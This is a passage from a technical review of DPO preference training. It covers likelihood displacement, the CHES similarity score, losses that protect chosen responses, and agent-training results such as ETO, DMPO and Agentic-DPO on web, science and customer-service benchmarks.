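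In one example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is usually preferred, so DPO raises its probability and lowers that of the second, the best of the three. The policy's average reward therefore falls. Expert pairs are lopsided in a similar way, since every comparison sets the expert's text against a failure and none compares two of the policy's own reasonable attempts.

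## Controlled experiments on the falling probability of chosen responses

Several teams have run small experiments to see when likelihood displacement happens, where the lost probability goes and whether it does any harm.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term. By their definition, displacement occurs when training lowers the loss and also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

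$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when the shopping agent's "Let me choose size M" replaces "I should pick the medium option first". It is catastrophic if much worse responses gain probability, for instance if the agent becomes more likely to order a large.

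### One prompt and one token

Other researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on the number of training examples or output tokens, or on the SFT phase before DPO. Razin and colleagues studied displacement in a setting with almost none of these complications. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it, and the model answers with a single token. After one epoch of SFT on such answers, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly picked prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token. They made ten runs for each pair of tokens and reported only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

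| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

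When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the chosen token went to its variants, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. The chosen token's probability also fell in runs that skipped SFT and in runs with IPO, a related preference loss, though sometimes only slightly.

Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two training steps, so they overstate the fall over a whole run. In the Gemma runs that preferred Yes to No, the chosen token's probability rose by 0.71 on average from start to finish, so under the definition above there was no displacement over the whole run. The catastrophic phase was also short in some cases. When OLMo trained on No over Never, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with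 a space in front. However, real DPO runs often use each pair only once, so the early phase may be the one that matters.

The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of the two. Razin and colleagues analysed training under a simplification that treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable. For a single-token pair, the log-probability of any third token $z$ then changes in proportion to

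$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards unrelated or opposite words. In Gemma-2B, the part of that difference lying along the "No" vector has length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has length 3.14. Razin and colleagues also prove that a single chosen token can't fall this way if the hidden embedding stays fixed, so the fall comes from the network changing how it represents the prompt.

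Displacement can also remain after training converges. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, the best response is less likely at the minimum of the loss than at the start, so training for longer wouldn't restore its initial probability.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

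$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2, \qquad S_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \qquad S_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. A higher score means that the chosen and rejected responses are more similar and, in theory, that the probability of the chosen response falls further. The score has the same form as the condition for this probability to fall at the first training step, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. The exact theorem gives each inner product its own coefficient. The score sets them all to one, although about 30% of the true coefficients are negative, so the evidence for its usefulness comes from experiments.

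The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with answers from different language models, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The pattern held for all three models and on a second dataset.

Edit distance, a simpler predictor, did much worse. Pal and colleagues had argued in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO lowers the probability of chosen responses especially when the edit distance is small, meaning that the two responses differ in few words. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by normalised edit distance, the chosen log-probability rose in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. The two results may be compatible, because UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers that different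 models wrote independently. It probably contains few pairs of long responses that differ only in one corrected step, where edit distance should matter most.

Response length strongly affects the score. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings on this dataset were positive, so extra rejected tokens tend to raise the score and extra chosen tokens tend to lower it. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of chosen and rejected tokens. A pair with 400 chosen tokens and 40 rejected tokens would then score −144,000, and swapping the two responses would give +14,400. Real embeddings vary, but the high-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses.

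### Training on refusals that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then looked for cases where displacement does harm. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more, with no other training goal. Each model generated its own preference pairs by writing two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The preferred answer was the refusal, and if both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

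DPO made both models less safe. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the loss pushed one refusal down in favour of another, much as it had with "Never" and "No", and some of the probability went to compliance.

The team compared three remedies: adding an SFT anchor on the chosen text, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and replacing the pairs with "gold" ones. The gold pairs used answers from many other models, with one that humans labelled a refusal as the chosen response and one they labelled a non-refusal as the rejected response. The table gives the average change in the chosen response's log-probability.

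| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on self-sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| The same pairs with an SFT anchor | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of the pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| Gold pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the anchor did, even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. So a fall in the chosen responses' probability is a poor measure of harm by itself. The filtered pairs mostly set a refusal against a non-refusal, and the probability that a particular refusal lost presumably went to other refusals.

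Filtering also shortened training. The training set had roughly 370 pairs, so keeping 5% left about 18, and a single pass over so few gives the model less opportunity to go wrong. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

The gold pairs are the closest in this study to pairs with a demonstration as the chosen response, and their chosen responses became more likely. But the rejected responses also came from other models, every pair clearly contrasted refusing with complying, and the learning rate was five times lower. Any of these could explain the rise just as well as the outside authorship of the chosen responses.

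### On-policy and off-policy starting points

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, separated chosen and rejected responses by source. The title refers to three tendencies they attribute to DPO: the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, training degrades into only suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses that appear in no pair.

In their theoretical argument, Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected probabilities. The gradient for the rejected probability is larger than the gradient for the chosen one by the factor $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$, and for $\beta$ below 1 the rejected gradient grows without limit as the rejected probability approaches zero. But training adjusts a network's parameters, not its output probabilities directly, and the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities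 always have the same magnitude. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues also find that the token-level gradients of the two sides have the same scale. The exploding gradient therefore comes mostly from differentiating with respect to probability, and their experiments are better evidence.

The toy model is a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses are chosen (one for each prompt), four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. Chosen and rejected responses each start at a probability of 0.12 to represent on-policy text or 0.02 to represent off-policy text, which gives four combinations. When both were on-policy, the chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost probability to the two unseen responses. This was still the mildest of the four cases, since the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability reached the unseen responses.

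The two cases are not quite comparable, however, because the off-policy run starts with much more probability outside the pairs. When all eight responses in the pairs start at 0.12, the two unseen responses share only 0.04. When the four chosen responses start at 0.02 instead and the four rejected ones stay at 0.12, the unseen responses share 0.44. Some of the difference between the cases may therefore come from these different starting points.

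Yan and colleagues repeated the four combinations on mathematics problems with the 13-billion and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English language models. For on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, Qwen. The table shows changes from the untrained model, with log-probabilities per token. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

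| Chosen side | Rejected side | Chosen log-prob. (13B / 33B) | Rejected log-prob. (13B / 33B) | Full marks (13B / 33B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2's best answer | Baichuan2's worst answer | −0.050 / −0.003 | −0.059 / −0.004 | +4.9 / +3.0 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2's worst answer | +0.051 / +0.158 | −0.306 / −0.073 | +0.6 / −0.3 |
| Baichuan2's best answer | Qwen's answer | +0.068 / +0.002 | −0.174 / −0.313 | −3.9 / 0.0 |
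| Dataset solution | Qwen's answer | +0.085 / +0.057 | −0.116 / −0.078 | −5.4 / +2.1 |

The self-sampled pairs were the only ones whose chosen responses became less likely, and they improved the models most. Pairs that set dataset solutions against the model's own worst answers raised the probability of the chosen responses but barely changed the scores. If the falling probability of chosen responses were the main problem with DPO, the results should have been the opposite.

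Yan and colleagues attribute the ranking to the rejected responses, whose probability fell most slowly in the self-sampled pairs. This explanation fits the best result but not the others. On the 13B model, the pairs that set dataset solutions against Baichuan2's answers had the steepest fall in rejected probability and still finished second.

The experiment has other weak points. The 13B model trained on the 33B model's answers because it couldn't produce enough good ones itself, so its "on-policy" pairs were only roughly on-policy. The averages also combine two test sets with very different results. Training the 33B model to prefer dataset solutions over its own worst answers raised its rate of full marks from 25.7% to 29.2% on problems from MATH, the dataset behind the training pairs, nearly matching the 29.9% from self-sampled pairs. On SuperCLUE-Math, a separate Chinese benchmark, the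 rate fell from 79.5% to 72.2%. The 33B model may have picked up habits specific to the training dataset, but the 13B model got slightly worse on MATH and slightly better on SuperCLUE-Math.

### Losses that protect the chosen side

The simplest protection is the SFT anchor, which adds the supervised loss on the chosen text to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

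Razin and colleagues show that this adds an upward push of $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the chosen side's log-probability, with $g_w$ and $g_l$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The chosen side then falls at the first step only if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1 + 2\lambda/\beta)\|g_w\|^2$, instead of just $\|g_w\|^2$. Razin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ for Llama and $\lambda = 1$ for Gemma, so the overlap would have to be 3 and 21 times as large as $\|g_w\|^2$. With Chen and Yuille's settings for Agentic-DPO the factor is 126, which makes a fall at the first step very unlikely. (They also tried training without the anchor.)

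Later in training, as the rejected response becomes very unlikely, DPO's push on the chosen response fades but the anchor's remains, as Yan and colleagues point out. The drawback is that the anchor also keeps pushing the policy towards the expert's exact phrasing.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, acts only when the chosen side has fallen below its starting probability:

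$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta m - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen side is at least as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the earlier example where both trajectories became less likely, the chosen side lost 10 and the scaled margin was 6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty of 5 cuts that margin to 1, and the gradient weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.27. The pair therefore keeps affecting training, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make the chosen side more likely again.

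Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the rejected side instead. They multiply its term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected sides since the reference policy, so setting $f = 1$ gives back the ordinary margin $m = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$.

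Yan and colleagues had tested the same loss under the name Flex-DPO, with separate values of $\beta$ for the two sides. For one training step, DPO-Shift's gain in the chosen side's probability over DPO is proportional to $(1-f)$ times the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$. On UltraFeedback the overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so lowering $f$ usually increases this gain. It also usually narrows the margin between the two sides.

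Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with 16 schedules for $f$ each and scored them on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o. Ten of the 32 runs beat plain DPO. Llama's best score was 6.738, against 6.513 for DPO, and Qwen's was 7.044, against 6.875. These gains are small for the best of 16 runs per model. The probability of the chosen responses rose much more clearly. With $f$ fixed at 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.475, compared with 18.996 for DPO, yet neither model beat DPO on MT-Bench at that setting. As in the mathematics experiment, making the chosen responses more likely did not reliably improve the model.

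*DPO-Shift* also considers setting $f$ above 1. In theory, this could raise both the chosen probability and the margin when the gradients point in opposite directions, as they may for very dissimilar pairs. With $f = 1.05$ on UltraFeedback, however, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

Bounded-DPO, introduced in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), limits the influence of the rejected response, which guarantees a lower bound on the chosen one's probability. For example, if a falling rejected response can add at most 40 to the margin, a margin of 60 requires the chosen response to add at least 20. *Rethinking DPO* argues that the SFT anchor and DPO-Positive both have shortcomings, and in its experiments Bounded-DPO outperformed the alternatives across several datasets, model sizes and benchmarks. The experiments covered few models and algorithms because of GPU limits, and they did not include versions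 of DPO that collect new pairs during training.

### What this implies for edited turns and full demonstrations

An edited turn keeps most of the failed turn's words, so the two form the kind of pair that these studies associate with displacement. In experiments, chosen responses lost more probability when the pair was more similar by the CHES score, and training on pairs of two refusals made models comply. It is an inference that corrected agent turns would have the same effect, because Razin, Yan, Yang and their colleagues did not train on corrected versions of a policy's own failed turns, and Pal's low-edit-distance datasets are only a partial substitute.

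CHES gives less guidance here than one might expect. The chosen and rejected turns have identical hidden embeddings over their shared opening, so these cancel in the difference between $S_w$ and $S_l$. If an edit changes only the last token of a turn, the two sums are equal and the score is exactly zero. It is also zero for every pair in the single-token experiment, where the chosen token's probability still fell by 0.21 to 0.96 from its peak. For very small edits, the unembedding vectors matter more. If an editor changes the agent's click from "small" to "medium", the difference between the unembedding vectors of those two words might favour "large", just as the difference between "No" and "Never" favoured "Yes". Nobody has tested this on an agent.

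Full demonstrations differ from the policy's failures in wording and often in length, so similarity is less likely to cause displacement. Some direct evidence supports this, since the chosen response became more likely in both experiments that took it from outside the policy, one using gold refusals and the other dataset solutions. Length could reverse the effect for some agents. An expert may finish a task in four turns while the policy repeats a failing search until it runs out of steps, and pairs with high CHES scores typically have a long rejected response and a short chosen one.

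None of the experiments above measures whether the policy lowers the loss on demonstrations by learning the expert's phrasing or formatting instead of better actions. In the Baichuan2 experiments, training on dataset solutions raised their probability without improving the average score. This could mean that the model learned the solutions' style, but the solutions may also have been too terse to teach it anything. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that directly measure reliance on surface cues.

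Nearly all of this evidence comes from single-turn responses. MT-Bench asks a follow-up question after each first answer, but the team used it only for evaluation. When a pair consists of whole agent trajectories, the two respond to different states after the first turn, so their hidden embeddings reflect different pages and tool outputs as well as different actions. These differences could make the embeddings less similar and reduce displacement, or the repeated format of tool calls could keep them similar. Computing the CHES score takes one forward pass over the data, so a developer could check agent pairs before training on them. But the score's link to displacement in multi-turn data would still need testing.

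## Agent experiments with the demonstration as the chosen side

In an agent benchmark, the policy's early turns create the states it faces later, and its final score depends on how well it handles them. Researchers have mostly tested demonstrations in these benchmarks by pairing an expert's whole trajectory, as the chosen side, with the policy's failed one. This pairing comes from exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). Song and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, and other teams have since re-run it on different models and tasks, with mixed results.

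### How ETO explores and trains

ETO begins with SFT on the demonstrations. The tuned policy then attempts every training task once. ETO pairs each attempt with the expert's run on the same task, takes the higher-scoring run as the chosen side, and discards ties. It trains the policy on these pairs with three epochs of DPO. In the next round, the updated policy attempts the same tasks again, and a copy of it replaces the old reference policy.

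The demonstrations stay the same throughout, so only the failures are new in later rounds. The rule also allows a demonstration to become the rejected side. For example, if GPT-4's demonstration scored 0.8 on a WebShop task and the agent later makes a perfect purchase, the agent's run becomes the chosen side.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Familiar test tasks | Unfamiliar test tasks | Average expert turns |
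|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 200 | none | 4.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 194 | 241 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 140 | 134 | 10.1 |

WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit, but ALFWorld doesn't. Some test tasks are unfamiliar to the agent. For example, a ScienceWorld agent might train on boiling water and then be tested on boiling lead.

### What ETO gained over supervised fine-tuning

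The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average rewards multiplied by 100. Best-of-10 takes ten attempts from the SFT policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A deployed agent couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the rewards. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) adds the policy's own successful runs to the demonstrations and runs SFT on the combined set. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly on the reward.

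| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best-of-10 | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

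Most of the improvement from the demonstrations came from SFT, before DPO started. On WebShop, SFT added 45 points to the untuned model's score and ETO added another 4. ETO still had the highest score in every column of the results table, and its largest gain was on unfamiliar science tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent had to find an animal. The SFT agent looked around the living room twice and chose a finger painting, while the ETO agent went outside and found a frog egg.

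Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the model solved 97 of 134 instead of 90, a difference chance could easily produce. The agreement across five test sets and the results on two other base models are better evidence. Llama-2-13B gained 4.4 points on WebShop and 11.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, and Mistral-7B gained 6.1 and 10.3.

The size of the gain also depends on the metric. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward rose by 12 points, but the success rate rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%. ScienceWorld gives reward for subgoals, so much of the increase in reward probably came from the agent getting further on tasks it still didn't finish.

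Song and colleagues conclude that comparing failures with expert trajectories is essential. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that adding a rejected side helped more than adding the policy's own successes to SFT. No method in the table starts from the tuned policy and pairs that policy's successes with its failures, so the gain might come from making failures less likely, whether or not an expert wrote the chosen side.

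### Decline over later rounds

ETO's scores improved for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and for one on ALFWorld. Further rounds lowered them, and on ALFWorld the scores after rounds two and three were below the initial SFT policy's. The main results use the best number of rounds for each benchmark. If the team chose those numbers from the test scores, those results are slightly inflated.

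*Trial and Error* attributes this to overfitting. The demonstrations are fixed and the agent explores the same tasks each time, so the pairs contain little variety and the policy learns their peculiarities. On ALFWorld, an all-or-nothing reward adds to the problem. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require new tasks or new demonstrations in the later rounds, which the paper leaves to future work.

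The loop itself may be another cause. Each round freezes a new reference policy, which resets every margin to zero. A pair that the policy learned from in round one therefore produces a full-strength gradient again in round two if the agent still fails the task. The same expert text is the chosen side each time, so repeated rounds could keep exaggerating its wording. The tie rule also removes tasks the agent has mastered, which leaves fewer pairs, drawn from the tasks where it is weakest. Nobody has measured either effect in ETO.

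### The step-level variant that collapsed

Song and colleagues also tested their step-level variant, which compares the agent's next turn with the expert's from the same state in a demonstration and uses the final reward to determine which is better.

With the same learning rate and $\beta$ as ordinary ETO, the WebShop score fell to 8.3, less than half the untuned model's 17.9. Cutting the learning rate tenfold and setting $\beta = 0.5$ raised it to 62.8, just under SFT's score. A mixture of whole-trajectory and single-turn pairs reached 64.3, below ETO's 67.4.

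They suggest that the final reward poorly measures the quality of a single turn. In the jacket example, an agent might sensibly open the size chart on turn 3 and then buy a small on turn 5. Turn 3 would then be labelled as rejected because the purchase was wrong. They didn't check how often this happened, and mislabelled turns don't obviously explain why the tuned policy ended up much worse than the untuned one.

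Single-turn pairs also change the policy more before they saturate, because their margin has fewer tokens to grow on. A five-turn demonstration yields up to five single-turn pairs, so training makes more updates over the same number of epochs. The recovery with gentler settings fits this explanation, but it also fits the noisy-label explanation.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) later tried to improve the labels by introducing IPR, which estimates the value of a turn by running the agent forward from it several times, and filters the resulting pairs with a threshold. These runs take a lot of compute on complex tasks.

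Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, argue that a few runs per turn still give a noisy estimate. They add a level between whole trajectories and single turns, where the chosen side is a group of consecutive expert turns, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple. The rejected side is an equally long sequence that the policy generates from the same starting point. Their method trains on all three levels together, beginning with short groups whose two sides differ clearly in reward. They report that it outperformed existing methods on three agent benchmarks.

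### ETO without demonstrations

Song and colleagues also ran a version without expert demonstrations. The untuned Llama model attempted WebShop tasks with some randomness, and the higher-scoring of its attempts at a task became the chosen side.

| Training, with no demonstrations | WebShop average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO on self-sampled pairs | 12.5 |
| RFT on the model's own successes | 48.4 |
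| RFT followed by ETO | 51.2 |

Preference training alone made the model worse, probably because an untuned model's better attempt is often still poor, and lowering the probability of the worse one doesn't teach the model what a good purchase looks like. Preference training added 2.8 points when it followed RFT, which trains directly on successful purchases.

This is the closest the ETO experiments come to comparing sources for the chosen side, but the comparison isn't fair because the policy with demonstrations started DPO at 63.1 and the one without started at 48.4. The results do show that DPO needs a competent starting policy, and on WebShop the demonstrations produced a much better one than the model's own successes did.

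### Re-runs by other teams

Three teams used ETO as a baseline for their own methods. They had a reason to be less careful with ETO's settings than with their own, but their results are still the best available check on the original results.

| Team | Model | Benchmark | SFT | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | WebShop | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| | | ScienceWorld, familiar | 56.8 | 68.5 |
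| | | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| Li and colleagues | CK-Pro-8B | GAIA, text questions | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| | | XBench-DeepSearch | 23.0 | 22.0 |
| Chen and Yuille | Qwen3.5-2B | τ-bench retail | 18.0 | 28.5 |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench retail | 20.4 | 32.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench retail | 21.7 | 20.9 |

ETO's advantage held up on the original benchmarks. But with the same base model, Shi and colleagues' SFT policy scored 56.8 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, while Song and colleagues' scored 67.4. This 10.6-point gap is larger than ETO's 6.4-point gain in the original experiment, so comparisons between ETO scores from different teams are not very informative.

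Li and colleagues applied ETO to research tasks that need web searches and many tool calls. GAIA questions take several steps to answer, and XBench-DeepSearch tasks require agents to collect evidence from many web sources. ETO gained about three correct answers out of 103 on GAIA and lost one out of 100 on XBench. These figures are averages over three runs, but the differences are still too small to show a clear effect.

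Li and colleagues also ran several rounds on the easiest GAIA questions. ETO improved at first but had fallen below the SFT policy by round three, as in the original ALFWorld experiment. They attribute this to ETO penalising every turn of a failed run equally, so that the policy unlearns correct behaviour. Their support for this is indirect: two methods that train on single turns held their gains through round three. IPR stayed at 56.4%, and their own Critical Step Optimization, which replaces one turn of a failed run, stayed at 61.5%. Those methods also differ from ETO in other ways, and Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the good turns in failed runs had become less likely.

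The source of the demonstrations may have contributed. In the original experiment, the policy had already trained on the chosen trajectories during SFT. Li and colleagues count about 71 million extra tokens per round for sampling ETO's full expert trajectories, on top of the 141 million that a simpler step-level method needed. If those trajectories were new to the policy, their wording would have been less familiar to it than in the original experiment.

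Chen and Yuille got the most erratic results. They used the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent handles a simulated customer's requests by talking and calling tools. ETO clearly beat SFT with the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it averaged 20.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Given that average and spread, at least one run must have scored about 14% or lower, below the untuned model's 16.5%.

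Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of preference learning on full trajectories. However, the spread was only about 2 points for the two smaller models, no more than for the other methods, so the explanation would also have to account for why the trouble appears only at the larger size. On their other two benchmarks, the 9B model scored higher with ETO than with SFT. It reached 92.5% versus 78.5% on StableToolBench, which tests tool calls, and 56.8% versus 45.6% on Mind2Web, which tests single steps in recorded web sessions.

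### DMPO and the length of the failed run

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) is the loss that weights early turns more heavily and divides by trajectory length. Shi and colleagues tested it on the same three benchmarks, always with the expert's trajectory as the chosen side and a failure of the SFT policy as the rejected side. In many failures the agent repeated the same action or produced meaningless words. They kept these failures in the training data for a "noisy" setting and removed them for a "clean" one.

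In the clean setting, DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop against ETO's 69.8, and 61.7 against 61.1 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. Its lead was larger on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, at 72.4 against 68.5. In the noisy setting, DMPO beat ordinary DPO on WebShop and every ScienceWorld test, mostly by 1 or 2 points, but scored lower on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both base models. The team tuned DMPO's extra setting, the discount factor, over ten values, so some of its small leads may come from the extra tuning.

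Cleaning up the failures mattered more than changing the loss. The cleanup raised DMPO's score from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* would suggest a smaller effect, since it found the quality of rejected responses to be far less important than that of chosen ones. The effect may be larger here because a looping agent's failures are unusually long and bad, while rejected chat responses tend to be reasonable attempts.

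Shi and colleagues tested the effect of length by sorting the noisy failures into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each, and training Mistral-7B on each group for ScienceWorld. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the failures got longer, while DMPO's held up. This fits the high CHES scores of pairs with long rejected sides. They credit DMPO's division by length, but its discount also reduces the influence of late turns, where a looping agent does most of its repeating, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

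*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) later applied the DMPO loss to agents that work in a command-line terminal. The chosen side of each pair is the higher-scoring of two runs in the same environment, so the paper is evidence more about DMPO than about demonstrations.

### Agentic-DPO's pairs

Chen and Yuille made single-turn pairs, the construction that collapsed in the ETO experiments, work with several additions. In Agentic-DPO, the policy first goes through SFT on the demonstrations, called the warm-up, and then through five rounds of preference training. In each round, the current policy writes four new candidates for every expert turn in a batch. The rejected side is the most probable valid candidate whose tool or arguments differ from the expert's. If there is none, the round skips that turn. The loss is DPO plus the SFT anchor.

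Suppose a τ-bench customer gives a name and postcode, and the expert uses them to look up the account. If three of the policy's candidates do the same and the fourth asks for an order number, the fourth becomes the rejected side. Four candidates were enough, since accuracy on StableToolBench stopped improving somewhere between two and four.

To keep the model from learning the expert's notation, Chen and Yuille also write each training pair in one of four formats, picked at random, with both sides in the same format. For example, one format writes the tool call as plain text, and another as a structured record between tags. Two of the formats also rename the tools, so that `find_user_id_by_name_zip` becomes `lookup_customer_by_name_zip` in both the call and the tool list. A further rewrite changes the history by inserting a wrong tool call and its error message before the expert's turn, followed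 by a brief thought about trying a different approach.

This removes much of the text mismatch in ETO's pairs. In the worked examples, a turn contains only the tool call and its arguments, so the margin compares decisions with little prose around them. Replies to the customer are harder to compare, because if their wording is treated as an argument, a paraphrase of the expert's answer would count as a mistake.

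### Agentic-DPO's results

The table shows success rates on τ-bench retail, averaged over three runs. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares groups of fresh attempts at the same task. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is a modified form of SFT that uses no rejected turns.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
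| SFT with the format changes | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

With the 9B model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled SFT's success rate, and the format changes account for only about 2 points of the 20-point gain. Its lead over GRPO is well within the spread between runs, which was 3.5 points for Agentic-DPO and 2.5 for GRPO. DFT achieved more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT without any rejected turns, so better use of the demonstrations alone can produce a good part of the improvement.

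The training trajectories and test tasks both come from τ-bench's public release. Any overlap between them would inflate the scores, including those of SFT. The list of training data gives the same size, 3,786 pairs, for τ-bench and StableToolBench, which may be a copying error.

On StableToolBench, the format changes raised scores more than Agentic-DPO did. The 2B model scored 57.1% with SFT alone, 83.4% with the format changes added, and 90.9% with Agentic-DPO as well. For the 9B model, the last step added only 1.9 points. Chen and Yuille also test the models on altered versions of these tasks, with renamed tools, extra text or distracting options. After SFT with the format changes, the 2B model scores 81.1% on the altered tasks in the main results, but about 61% in a breakdown by type of alteration. Agentic-DPO's advantage on these tasks is therefore either about 4 points or about 26.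 The runs behind the lower score varied by more than 20 points, so one or more may have failed.

The gains were smaller on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a 9B model trained on one public collection of tool-use data was tested without further training. On the live portion, Agentic-DPO scored 57.2%, about a point above the untuned model's 56.1%, while SFT lowered the score to 51.5%.

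### Removing one part at a time

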